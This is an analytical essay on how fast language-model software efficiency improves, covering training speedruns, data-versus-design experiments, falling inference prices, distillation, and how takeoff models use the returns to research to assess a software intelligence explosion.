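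The early rate is misleading because contestants started from a recipe close to that of GPT-2, from 2019, and could immediately use five years of published improvements. METR classified most of the first 20 records as importing or adapting existing ideas, and a third of the later records as introducing new ideas. Imported ideas made training 6.7 times as fast, adapted ideas 3.0 times and new ideas 1.6 times.

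Gundlach therefore spreads the gain over the seven years since GPT-2 and gets 1.61× a year. Nearly all of the gain came from using fewer operations, and running the same operations faster contributed only about 1.1×. For 2019 to 2023, this rate implies a gain of 6.8×, while the experiments of Gundlach and colleagues predict 2.9×. Gundlach suspects that some speedrun tricks work only on this benchmark or at this size, but also that the experiments missed some real innovations.

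Small contests select for methods that help early in training. The Yale students tried several optimisers that keep a slowly changing average of past training steps. These need more than 1,500 steps to warm up, and a speedrun now lasts about 1,450, but they might help in a longer run. Keller Jordan, who founded the contest, has also said that some of the tricks that work in speedruns probably won't work in larger models. Still, Gundlach found similar gains at 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters, and developers later used the Muon optimiser, invented for the third record, to train the large Chinese models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

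The students' own record shows both measures of progress in one experiment. They added a small correction, with 36 new parameters, to the model's attention layers. In runs scheduled for 1,410 steps, the old recipe finished at an average loss of 3.2832 and the new one at 3.2787, which is the gain on a fixed number of steps. To get below 3.28, the old recipe needed a 1,440-step schedule and 80.4 seconds on the students' own machine, while the new one needed 1,410 steps and 79.8 seconds. The new recipe therefore reached this fixed capability in 0.7% less time. The improvement is so small that the students had to run each version ten times to distinguish it from noise.

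Another contest, Slowrun, fixes the training budget. In the main track, run by Q Labs, contestants may train for at most an hour on eight H100s, and the lowest loss wins. The baseline loss was 3.402. Successive records directly measure the gain on a fixed budget, but in units of loss, which are hard to translate into the capabilities that matter to a forecaster.

The most tightly controlled experiment is a speedrun track where contestants may change only the optimiser and are scored on the number of steps needed to reach a target. AI agents run by the company Prime Intellect took 2,930 steps, against 2,990 for the best human entry. The agents were good at tuning and combining known methods but had trouble inventing new ones.

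Contests also give some idea of how much work progress takes. METR (2026) estimates from interviews with two prolific contributors that each further 1% speed-up of the main speedrun takes about 16 hours of human work, and it found no clear sign that this is rising. The estimate is rough, partly because people rarely record the time they spend on ideas that fail.

### Better data or better designs

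All the experiments so far keep the training text fixed, so they cannot measure gains from better data. Beren (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that better data is the main cause of recent progress. Alibaba's Qwen3 has almost the same architecture as Meta's Llama 2, from two years earlier, but performs much better. Beren attributes nearly all of the difference to Qwen3's training data, which is larger and much closer to the tasks that benchmarks test. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, and Beren expects it still to be better than Qwen3 on questions about obscure forum posts from 2008.

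Beren based this judgement on experience and proposed testing it by training old and new designs on both old and new data. Dwarkesh Podcast's *pretraining progress is mostly data* reports a 2026 version of that experiment. The team took one public model recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained combinations of them with up to 10^19 FLOP. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks rather than on loss, because a model's loss depends on the text used to measure it.

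At the largest budget, six years of better data reduced the compute needed for a given score 12-fold (1.51× a year), and six years of better model recipes reduced it 3.7-fold (1.24× a year). Changing both together reduced it about 15-fold (1.57× a year), far less than the 44-fold reduction that multiplying the two separate gains would give. The team describes the gains as mostly independent because adding a model effect and a data effect explains 88% of the variation in scores. But effects that add up in benchmark points don't necessarily multiply as compute savings.

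The result supports Beren's claim for small models and easy benchmarks, but it may not hold at the frontier. Careful filtering helps a small model a lot because it has little capacity to spare for low-quality text. A large model can tolerate more of that text, and may run out of the best text if the filter is too strict. The ranking of datasets also depends on the test. The Pile, a collection that includes code, patents and legal opinions, did worse than the older web text from 2019, probably because the benchmarks are mainly multiple-choice questions in ordinary English.

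The comparison also undervalues some of the work on model design. The Dwarkesh Podcast team points out that much of this work made larger runs possible, by keeping training stable or fitting a model into memory. Such a change may save no compute at 10^19 FLOP, where the old design works well, but can add much more capability at a budget where the old design fails. A fixed-capability measure taken on small models doesn't capture that gain.

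Gundlach is more sceptical about the gains from better data. Andrej Karpathy, whose code was the speedrun's starting point, matched the largest GPT-2 on one benchmark with under 30 billion tokens of filtered educational text, while the original probably took about 100 billion. But OpenAI had trained GPT-2 on many passes through a small dataset, so some of the saving came from using more distinct text and repeating it less, which OpenAI could have done in 2019 without better text. Gundlach guesses that improving quality alone, with the amount of data held fixed, gave a gain of 2× to 4×, though quality may matter more on specialised tests such as advanced mathematics.

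Karpathy says his later project, nanochat, can match GPT-2 for $73, compared with about $43,000 in 2019 (quoted in Willison, 2026). The total cost therefore fell 600-fold in seven years, or 2.5× a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* roughly breaks this down into 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from better learning algorithms, 2.5× from engineering and 8× from data. The breakdown is a guess, but without the hardware gains the fall is about 100-fold, or 1.9× a year, which is close to the rates from the controlled experiments.

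These rates are all well below the 6× to 20× a year from comparisons and fits of recent models. One likely reason is that none of the experiments includes post-training. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was worth as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute. According to the Epoch AI essay, capabilities also rose over the year before February 2026 with little growth in training compute. A steeper line on the graph cannot explain that rise, because a developer benefits from it only by using more training compute. Better data could, including the tasks and examples that companies now buy for reinforcement learning, but no public experiment has applied old and new post-training methods to the same base model to find out how much of the rise it explains.

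## Falling prices for a fixed level of performance

Most of the rates so far concern training compute, but the cost of using a model depends on the compute needed to run it. Processing one token takes about two operations per active parameter, so the compute for a task is roughly twice the number of active parameters times the number of tokens the model reads and writes. The amount of training text does not affect this figure, so two models can take the same compute to train and very different amounts to run.

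To see how this affects the supply of AI workers, suppose a cluster performs 10^18 useful operations a second. A model with 50 billion active parameters needs 10^11 operations per token, so the cluster can process ten million tokens a second, enough for 100,000 copies working at 100 tokens a second each. The cluster could run 200,000 copies of an equally good model with 25 billion active parameters. But if that model needed twice as many tokens per task, the 200,000 copies would get no more done than the original 100,000. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* compares gains in running efficiency to population growth among automated researchers.

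Outsiders rarely know how much compute a commercial model uses to answer a question, but they know its price. Most of the evidence on running efficiency therefore comes from prices, which also reflect hardware costs and profits.

### From benchmark prices to running efficiency

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, measured the cost of running a whole benchmark. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used, from Epoch AI's records, by the lowest price any provider charged at the time, from archived copies of the Artificial Analysis website. The prices cover April 2024 to November 2025. The benchmarks are GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), a mock version of AIME (a mathematics competition) and SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software).

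They then fitted the equation

log(price) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × t

where t is the date in years and logit(score) is the log-odds of a correct answer. The coefficient β₂ gives the yearly change in price among models with the same score. In the main analysis they left out any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and price.

The price of reaching a given score fell 5.3× a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7× a year on AIME, which the paper summarises as 5× to 10×. The estimate for SWE-bench Verified is 4.7× a year, but it uses only 13 data points and its uncertainty interval includes no change in price.

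Part of the fall could come from companies accepting lower profits. To reduce this effect, Gundlach and colleagues repeated the analysis with open models only. Anyone with suitable chips can run an open model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. The researchers then divided the result by 1.43, their figure for the yearly fall in hardware costs. On GPQA Diamond, this leaves 4.60/1.43, or 3.22× a year, as the contribution of better software.

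| Yearly fall in the price of a given score | GPQA Diamond | Mock AIME |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 5.3× (2.4 to 11.5) | 11.7× (5.3 to 25.9) |
| Open models | 4.6× (2.2 to 9.6) | 4.7× (1.9 to 11.3) |
| Open models, after dividing by hardware gains | 3.2× (1.5 to 6.8) | 3.3× (1.4 to 7.9) |

The figure of 1.43 is based on the cost of a given amount of computing falling 30% a year. But the cited source, an Epoch AI estimate, has performance per dollar improving by about 30% a year, which is a factor of 1.3. Using that factor would leave 3.5×, a small change compared with the width of the interval.

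The choice of models matters far more. When Gundlach and colleagues included every open model, the GPQA price fell only 1.2× a year, which is slower than hardware improved, so software would have contributed nothing. They explain that developers design many models for speed or other skills, and that a buyer who cares about cost would ignore those models. Excluding them is reasonable, but it also raises the measured rate of decline. A later model stays in the sample only if no earlier one beats it on both price and performance, so random variation in prices would produce some decline even without progress.

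Competition may also explain less than the table suggests. Restricting the sample to open models divides the yearly factor by 1.2 on GPQA Diamond but by 2.5 on AIME. A company charges the same for a token whether the question is about science or mathematics, so shrinking profits should affect both benchmarks about equally. Developers of closed models probably made faster technical progress in mathematics, in which case 3.3× is too low for the best of them.

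As a check, the paper cites an experimental study by Saad-Falcon and colleagues, which found that energy efficiency improved 3.1× from 2023 to 2025 with hardware held constant. That is about 1.8× a year, well below 3.2×. About 3× a year is a sensible central estimate for running efficiency, but the evidence for it is thin.

### Rising costs at the frontier

While the price of a given score was falling, the cost of running the best model available rose by 3× to 18× a year. Both can happen at once. For example, if the price of a given level of performance falls tenfold, but a slightly better result takes 100 times as much compute to run, the best result costs ten times as much as before. In an extreme case, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model at high effort on ARC-AGI, a test of visual puzzles.

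Developers therefore did not reach record scores on a fixed running budget. To estimate how much of the improvement came from higher spending, Gundlach and colleagues fitted scores first to date alone, then to date and price together. On GPQA Diamond, the log-odds of a correct answer rose by 1.30 a year in the first fit and by 0.68 in the second. If models score 50% one year, models a year later would score about 79% with prices rising as they did, but 66% at the same price. Roughly half the progress therefore accompanied higher spending.

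The difference was smaller on the other two benchmarks. Holding price fixed lowered the yearly gain from 2.6 to 2.2 on AIME and from 1.1 to 0.89 on SWE-bench Verified. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning improved mathematics and programming without directly raising running costs. These estimates use all the models on the price-performance frontier. Among the seven that set records on GPQA Diamond, including price made no difference, but seven models are too few to separate the effects of price and date.

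The second fit implies a rate for the fixed-capability measure too. On GPQA Diamond, spending ten times as much adds 0.57 to the log-odds, so a yearly gain of 0.68 is equivalent to a 16-fold increase in spending (10^(0.68/0.57)). The equation for price, fitted to the same 53 data points, gave only 5.3×. The rates differ because the price equation minimises errors in price, while the second fit minimises errors in scores. With data this scattered, neither is clearly right, and the reported rate of 5.3× is at the low end of what the sample supports.

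As frontier models use more compute per task, a developer can run fewer copies of the best model on the same chips. If each new model takes three times as much compute per task as the last, those chips can do only a third as many tasks with it. They can still do more tasks than before at last year's level of ability. A forecast of the number of AI workers therefore has to specify whether it counts copies of the newest model or workers of a fixed ability.

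The philosopher Toby Ord thinks these costs could become a lasting burden. In a series of essays introduced by *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, he argues that the cost of running AI agents may be growing even faster than the length of the tasks they can do. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the cost of any given capability soon falls. If the cost fell tenfold each year, a task that first cost $50,000 would cost $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. If it fell fivefold each year, the task would still cost $2,000 after two years. Falling costs help users who can wait, but a developer who uses the newest model for research has to pay the initial price each time.

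### Why prices per token fall faster

Cottier, Snodin and colleagues (2025), in a study for Epoch AI, measured the price per token and found much faster declines of 9× to 900× a year, with a median of 50×. For each of six benchmarks, they chose levels such as GPT-4's score, tracked the cheapest model that reached each level and fitted a line to the prices. Matching GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023 and $0.12 in December 2024.

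The price per token can be misleading because models use different numbers of tokens. Suppose an old model answers a question with 2,000 tokens at $10 per million, which costs two cents. A new model charges $1 per million but reasons at length and uses 10,000 tokens, so the answer costs one cent. The price per token has fallen tenfold, but the task still costs half as much as before. If prices are proportional to compute, the same chips can do twice as many tasks.

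The cost of a capability can also fall while the price per token rises. Epoch AI compares two OpenAI models that each solved about 27% of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. In April 2025, o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens, while in December GPT-5.2 used only about 5 million. Each GPT-5.2 token cost about three times as much, but the total cost still fell roughly threefold in eight months, or 5× a year.

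Token counts probably explain only a small part of the gap between the two studies. Cottier and colleagues left out reasoning models because these use so many tokens. They also checked six of their trends against the cost of running the whole benchmark. In the trend with the largest discrepancy, the price per token fell 400× a year, while the cost of running the whole benchmark fell 200× a year.

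Gundlach and colleagues also point out that their data begin later, and that prices may fall unusually fast when a technology is new. This explanation is not very convincing, because Cottier and colleagues' median rate of decline rose from 50× to 200× a year when they excluded data from before January 2024. A later start would lower the estimate only if the decline slowed after early 2025, when the Cottier data end.

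The number of models probably matters more. The study by Cottier and colleagues uses 36 separate prices, and some of its trend lines have only four points, so one very cheap model can make a line much steeper. Gundlach and colleagues used almost ten times as many models per benchmark. The level of performance matters too. In their data, the price of reaching the highest band of GPQA scores fell 31× a year, while the price of reaching the lowest fell only 1.7×. Epoch AI now considers the per-token study less than ideal evidence, partly because developers may have trained models for the benchmarks. It estimates the overall trend at very roughly 5× to 10× a year.

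Prices can also fall when the model has not changed. In September 2022 the price of GPT-3 fell from $60 to $20 per million tokens. OpenAI may have found cheaper ways to run the model, accepted a lower profit, or both. Cottier and colleagues found no clear evidence that lower profits explain the falling prices, but they did not try to estimate profits.

### Prices in 2026

Large price cuts continued in 2026. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* reports that the three largest AI companies all cut prices within weeks of each other that summer. OpenAI lowered the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, its cheapest model, from $1 to $0.20 per million input tokens. This fivefold cut is about as large as the GPQA estimate of one year's price decline. The timing suggests that competition played a part, so the entire cut should not be counted as a gain in software efficiency.

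Du (2026) estimates in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* that token prices fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026, or about 2.9× a year. Prices halved every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier models, or 1.9× and 1.6× a year. These rates are lower than those for a fixed score, probably because the models in each tier also improved. Developers can use efficiency gains either to charge less for the same performance or to offer a better model at a similar price.

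Epoch AI's *Data Insights* provides more direct evidence on the supply of AI workers. In November 2026 it estimated that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6× in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6×. Growth in computing capacity does not explain the remaining factor of about 1.8. This factor may differ from the decline in the cost of a fixed capability, because the agents that companies run may also have changed.

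### Training more to run for less

Developers can also reduce running costs by spending more on training. The Chinchilla rule minimises training compute but does not account for the cost of running the model. A smaller model trained on much more text can perform equally well and cost less to run. The venture capital firm a16z lists this among the causes of falling prices.

Villalobos and Atkinson estimated in 2023 that cutting a model's running compute tenfold takes roughly 10 to 100 times as much training compute, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. Suppose a model takes 10^25 FLOP to train and 10^27 FLOP to run over its lifetime. If the tenfold cut takes ten times as much training compute, the total falls from 1.01 × 10^27 to 2 × 10^26 FLOP. If it takes 100 times as much, the total rises slightly, to 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP. The trade is therefore most attractive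 for models a company expects to run a lot.

A developer that makes this trade can support more AI workers on the same chips, so the gain matters for forecasts of AI labour. But it requires no better algorithms or data. The new model takes less compute to run and more to train, so running efficiency seems to improve while training efficiency seems to get worse. Reasoning models do the reverse when they use more running compute to reach a score that would otherwise take a larger training run. Judging whether software has improved therefore requires considering training and running compute together.

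### If the frontier stops advancing

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes claims that distillation is the main cause of the threefold yearly fall in running compute. A commenter objected that distillation should give only a one-time gain. It makes small models much better when developers first adopt it, but after that, they should improve only as fast as the large models they learn from.

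Byrnes replied with an example in which Alice distils an older version of Anthropic's Claude Opus into a model with 100 billion parameters, and Bob distils a newer version into one with 40 billion. Bob's model loses more in distillation but has a better teacher, so the two models could get the same scores, with Bob's using 40% as much compute per token. This reduction in compute can therefore recur with each new teacher, even if the distillation method never improves. The commenter accepted that a better teacher would help a student of fixed size, but still questioned whether training on reasoning examples should count as better data or better algorithms.

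The example shows how distillation could keep lowering costs, but not how much of the actual decline it caused. The faster fall in prices at high scores is consistent with Byrnes's account, but Gundlach and colleagues note that mixture-of-experts designs could also explain it. Epoch AI lists other causes that do not depend on a better teacher, such as handling long texts more efficiently and training models to reason more concisely. Anthropic, for instance, made Claude Sonnet 4's reasoning much less wordy than Claude Sonnet 3.7's. Byrnes also acknowledges having no experience training language models.

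If frontier models stopped improving, small models distilled from them could close only part of the gap, because a model below a certain size probably cannot have strong general abilities, however good the distillation. Epoch AI adds that heavily distilled models tend to be brittle and do better on benchmarks than in general use, so part of the measured saving may not carry over to real work.

If Byrnes is right, such a stall could greatly reduce the number of AI workers. Suppose distillation from improving teachers accounts for a factor of 2 out of the yearly 3.2×. After three years, the same chips could run about 33 times as many workers of a given ability with that factor, but only about four times as many without it. So a forecast that assumes frontier capability has stalled should not also assume that running costs will keep falling threefold a year.

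## What takeoff models with one software parameter require

In takeoff models, better software lets a developer train a more capable AI with the same compute, run more AI workers of a given ability on the same chips, or both. Most published models represent software with a single number, usually called software efficiency. The right measured rate of progress to use for that number depends on what the model multiplies by it.

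If a takeoff model multiplies training compute by the software parameter to predict new capabilities, it needs the forward-looking factor at the frontier, which is how much more compute the old software would need to match the new AI model. If the parameter instead determines how many AI workers can run on the available chips, the takeoff model needs the yearly fall in the compute required to run a fixed capability.

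### Software as a multiplier on training compute

Epoch AI's Direct Approach (2023) forecasts when transformative AI, which could change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, will arrive. It first estimates how much compute developers would need, using 2023 algorithms, to train a model whose scientific papers experts could hardly tell from human ones. For each year, it then multiplies spending on the largest training run by the computation a dollar buys and by the gain from better algorithms. The product is effective compute, and transformative AI arrives when effective compute exceeds the estimated requirement. With the default settings, the median arrival year is 2029.

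Epoch AI takes its rate of software progress, 0.4 orders of magnitude (2.5×) a year, from Erdil and Besiroglu's study of image classifiers. Because progress towards transformative AI may be faster or slower, Epoch AI multiplies the 0.4 by an adjustment from a staff poll. The median adjustment, about 0.66, lowers the rate to 1.8× a year. The technical appendix starts from 0.55 orders of magnitude instead, which gives 2.3× a year after the adjustment. That figure fits the range from an older staff poll that the image classifier study was meant to replace.

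Since the requirement does not depend on the software rate, a change in the rate directly changes the forecast. Suppose the requirement is 100,000 times today's effective compute and physical training compute grows 4.5× a year. Effective compute reaches the requirement in about five and a half years if software improves 1.8× a year, and in three years if it improves 10×. The Direct Approach also caps the total gain from algorithms, with a median cap of about five orders of magnitude. Software would reach that cap in two decades at 1.8× a year and in about five years at 10×.

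Tom Davidson's compute-centric model (2023) and Epoch AI's GATE (2025) also multiply training compute by software efficiency, according to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). Both divide AI research into many tasks, and AI can do more of them as effective compute grows. This adds to research effort, which improves software and raises effective compute again. Davidson's model originally predicted human-level AI in 2040, but with updated data it predicts the late 2020s or early 2030s, because compute and algorithms improved faster than Davidson expected. GATE predicts 2034.

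The *AI Futures Model* also uses effective compute, but bases its compute requirement on METR's time horizon. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) explains that the model's original version used assumed horizons to set the effective compute needed for an "Automated Coder". An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

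Setting the requirement this way makes the forecast less sensitive to errors in the assumed rate of software progress. A faster assumed rate implies that past models differed more in effective compute, so each doubling of the horizon took more effective compute and the requirement is higher. The forecast date therefore hardly changes as long as compute and software keep growing at their past rates. But the software rate matters a lot if compute departs from its trend. If training compute has been growing 4.5× a year and then stops growing, progress towards the requirement takes 2.4 times as long with software improving 3× a year, and 1.7 times as long with software improving 10× a year.

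| Model | What software efficiency multiplies | What sets its rate |
|---|---|---|
| Direct Approach (2023) | Training compute | Image classifiers (2.5× a year), adjusted by a staff poll |
| Davidson's compute-centric model (2023) | Training compute | Research inputs within the model |
| GATE (2025) | Training compute | Research inputs within the model |
| AI Futures Project's takeoff forecast (April 2025) | Research labour, counted in a single unit | Research inputs within the model |
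| Eth and Davidson (2025) | AI research labour, with one rate for training and running | 4× a year, between estimates from training compute and from token prices |
| Davidson and Houlden (2025) | AI research labour | Training efficiency, mainly in computer vision |
| AI Futures Model (December 2025) | Training compute | Research effort, including the quality of AI's research judgement |

The rate from Erdil and Besiroglu's fit suits the Direct Approach only if better software saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. If the proportion grows with scale, a rate estimated from models below the frontier is too low.

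### One rate for training and running

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), Eth and Davidson ask what would happen if AI could do every task in AI research and the supply of chips stopped growing. They assume that the compute needed to train a model of a given ability and the compute needed to run it both halve about every six months, so each falls by a factor of about four a year. Six months is a compromise between the eight-month halving time for the compute needed to train language models, which they consider too slow, and the roughly four-month halving time for the price per token, which they consider too fast.

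They give three reasons for using one rate. They expect training and running efficiency to improve at similar speeds. A developer can also turn a gain in training efficiency into a more capable model by spending the same compute on a larger training run. Finally, they define a doubling of software broadly: a gain in capability counts as one if it raises the AI's total cognitive output as much as doubling the number of copies would.

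With this definition, a single number can represent both more workers and better ones, but that number is hard to measure. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, point out that nobody knows whether a researcher who is twice as smart is worth as much as two researchers. Unlimited copies of GPT-2 would arguably achieve very little, and a small improvement in the best researchers might be worth more than many extra copies.

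Even without this problem, training and running efficiency may improve at different rates. Suppose new software reaches an old capability with half the parameters and half the training text. Training compute falls fourfold, because it depends on parameters multiplied by tokens, but the compute to run the model falls only twofold per token. If gains always came in this form, a 10× yearly gain in training efficiency would mean a 3.2× yearly gain in running efficiency, which equals the estimate Gundlach and colleagues derived from prices. The match may be a coincidence, because distillation and longer reasoning also affect running costs, but it shows that the two published rates are compatible.

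The AI Futures Project prefers not to rely mainly on efficiency because it expects improvements in "research taste" to matter more. Research taste is how well AI chooses research directions, selects experiments and learns from the results. In the project's model, better taste alone can keep progress accelerating if taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. With one forecaster's settings, the model gives a 26% chance that superintelligence arrives within a year after an Automated Coder. The forecaster raises this to 30% after considering factors outside the model.

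### Why r = 1 is the threshold

A model in which AI improves itself needs a rule for how much progress a given amount of research produces. Most use a law of motion that the economist Charles Jones developed in the 1990s for technological progress in the whole economy:

dA/dt = δ × R^λ × A^(1 − β)

Here A is software efficiency, R is research effort and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1, and a value below 1 means that researchers working at the same time partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β is positive, so each further percentage improvement in software takes more research than the last. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of software:

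g = δ × R^λ / A^β

Suppose that research effort and software both grow at steady rates, g_R and g_A. The growth rate g is constant only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast, so λ × g_R = β × g_A. Therefore

λ/β = g_A / g_R.

This ratio is r, the returns to software research. If λ is 1, r is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Researchers can estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort over the years when humans did the research.

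Once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling software efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers. The amount of research, R, is therefore proportional to software efficiency, A, and the growth rate of software is proportional to A^(λ − β). If λ is greater than β, or equivalently r is greater than 1, each improvement makes the next one come sooner. This leads to a software intelligence explosion, in which AI progress keeps accelerating with no growth in hardware or human researchers. If r is below 1, progress slows down. If r is exactly 1, software grows at a constant exponential rate.

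Eth and Davidson illustrate this with a single AI that writes one research paper a month. After two papers, efficiency doubles and the same chips can run two AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two AIs need three months to write them. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four AIs need four and a half months. Each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, with only twice as many AIs to write them, so progress slows. This corresponds to an r of about 0.63.

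Now suppose each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, for an r of about 1.7. The first doubling takes two months, the second one and a half, and the third just over one. Each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the last, so the total never exceeds eight months, however many doublings there are. The model therefore implies infinite efficiency within eight months, which no real process could reach. Eth and Davidson expect r to fall as software approaches the physical limits of the hardware, but they see no reason why the first AIs that can automate research should already be close to those limits.

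With λ at 1, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes a month and r is 3, the next four take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but software still improves about 30-fold in a little under a year. So an r below 1 rules out a lasting acceleration, but progress can still be very fast for a year.

### Published estimates of r

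Estimating r requires data on research effort as well as software. Research effort is usually approximated by the number of researchers or published papers in a field. Ho and Whitfill counted papers on natural language processing and deep learning, and got a central estimate of r well above 1 for language models.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* compares estimates from several sources, including Davidson and Houlden's 2025 study of how quick and big a software intelligence explosion would be, and Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho's 2024 survey of ways to estimate r. Eth and Davidson report further values from Epoch AI.

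| Estimate | Field | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.9 | 1.1 to 3.2 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.3 | 0.7 to 2.1 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Epoch AI, reported by Eth and Davidson | Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Epoch AI, reported by Eth and Davidson | Data efficiency in reinforcement learning | 1.6 | |
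| Epoch AI, reported by Eth and Davidson | Linear programming | 1.1 | |
| Epoch AI, reported by Eth and Davidson | Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 | |
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer chess | 0.8 | 0.5 to 1.1 |
| Eth and Davidson | AI software overall, before adjusting for fixed hardware | | 1 to 4 |
| Eth and Davidson | AI software overall, with hardware fixed | | 0.5 to 2 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but most of the ranges include values on both sides of 1. The estimates also share a lot of data and a simple law of motion, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. The estimates for chess programs and solvers for logic problems may have little bearing on language models.

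Eth and Davidson's range of 1 to 4 for r relies heavily on judgement. They think r could be up to twice as high as the data on training algorithms imply, because better training combines with other gains, such as running models faster and building better tools around them. They allow for up to another doubling because efficiency data miss many gains in capability. They then lower the range to between 0.5 and 2, because researchers in a software intelligence explosion would not have the growing supply of hardware that past researchers had.

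Counting language-model papers misses relevant work from other fields. For example, language models often use residual connections, which came largely from computer vision. Ho and Whitfill therefore also tried measuring the inputs at OpenAI, but this leaves out academic work that its researchers benefit from but the company did not pay for. Academic staff and compute have probably grown more slowly than those of AI companies, so including them would lower the measured growth of research effort and raise the estimate of r. However, ideas from outside the leading companies may be less useful at the scale of those companies' models, in which case leaving out academic inputs biases the estimate less.

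### How the software rate changes r

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that research staff at leading AI companies grows about 2.4× a year, a natural-log rate of 0.86. If staff is the only research input, r is the log rate of software progress divided by 0.86. For software progress of 3× a year, r is 1.10/0.86, or about 1.3.

Experiments also need compute, which has grown faster than staff. Ho and Whitfill use OpenAI's figures, in which staff grew at a rate of 0.85 a year and compute at 1.3. They weight each input by its share of research spending. Compute accounts for an estimated 59% to 75%, so they give it a weight of 0.67. Total research input then grows at 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85, or 1.15 a year, which lowers every estimate of r by about a quarter.

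These estimates describe the past, when both the number of researchers and the compute for experiments were growing. In a software intelligence explosion, only the supply of AI researchers would grow. If the same weights apply, doubling the number of researchers multiplies research effort by 2^0.33, or 1.26, rather than by 2. Ho and Whitfill therefore divide r by three when the compute for experiments stays fixed.

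| Yearly fall in compute for a fixed capability | r, staff only | r, staff and experiment compute | Value to compare with 1 if experiment compute stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| 10× | 2.7 | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| 16× | 3.2 | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| 60× | 4.8 | 3.6 | 1.2 |

The role of compute matters at least as much as the software rate. If researchers are the only input, software progress of 2.4× a year is enough to reach the threshold. Counting past growth in experiment compute raises the required rate to 3.2× a year. If experiment compute also stays fixed during the explosion, the required rate is about 31× a year, which is above nearly every estimate except the highest catch-up rates.

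How much the rate matters also depends on how close r is to 1. Suppose staff is the only input, AI has just taken over all the research, and its first doubling of software takes a month. At 3× a year, each later doubling is only slightly faster than the one before, and all the doublings together take about seven months. They take 2.8 months at 10× and 2.4 at 60×, so the forecast changes much more between 3× and 10× than between 10× and 60×. With experiment compute fixed, however, 10× and 60× fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

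Using the wrong measure can also change r substantially. Suppose the compute to train a model of fixed capability falls 10× a year while the compute to run it falls 3.2×. A modeller who wants the number of AI workers should use the running rate, which gives an r of about 1.4 with staff as the only input. Using the training rate instead gives 2.7. Part of the difference could be legitimate if the modeller also wants to count improvements in each worker's ability, but the modeller then needs evidence on how much research those improvements are worth.

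### Why catch-up rates may not belong in r

The rates of 16× and 60× come from Scher's comparisons of released models. They include savings from distillation, from copying approaches already known to work and from efficient companies matching the capabilities of wasteful ones. None of these savings is a measure of how much the leader's software improves when the leader doubles its research.

Estimating r from a catch-up rate and the leader's staff growth also mixes different groups of researchers. The catch-up rate includes work by many companies and universities, while the staff growth covers one company or a few. The estimate is too low if the other groups grew more slowly than the leader, and too high if the progress came from reusing the leader's discoveries. These errors could partly cancel, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel exactly.

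Using a rate near 3× a year does not necessarily give a more reliable r. Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate covers language models from 2012 to 2023, but the staff growth rate of 0.86 a year refers mainly to the period since ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Calculating r from these two figures assumes that staff grew equally fast in the earlier period. If research input grew by only 0.5 a year from 2012 to 2023, for example, software progress of 3× a year would give an r of 2.2 rather than 1.3.

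The mismatch can go the other way with recent rates. The capability index implies a rate of less than 2× a year before April 2024, which gives an r below 0.8, and about 13× a year afterwards, which gives an r of about 3. The true returns to research are unlikely to have jumped so much in a single month. Besides the effects of reasoning models, the faster pace may reflect delayed results from earlier research.

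The formula r = g_A/g_R also requires software and research effort to grow at steady rates. When software accelerates while staff keeps growing at the same rate, the ratio can give a misleading estimate of r even if both rates cover the same months. Fitting the law of motion to yearly figures for software and research effort would give a better estimate. Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate for software and had to assume it was constant.

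*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* has a smaller mismatch. Its estimate of running efficiency relies mainly on prices from April 2024 to November 2025, while its figure for staff growth begins in late 2022. The paper lists this among its weaknesses.

### Compute for experiments

Dividing r by three assumes that extra researchers can always make up for missing compute, although with diminishing benefit. Ho and Whitfill note that if research strictly needs both, research effort would eventually depend only on the compute available for experiments, and no value of r could produce an explosion on fixed hardware.

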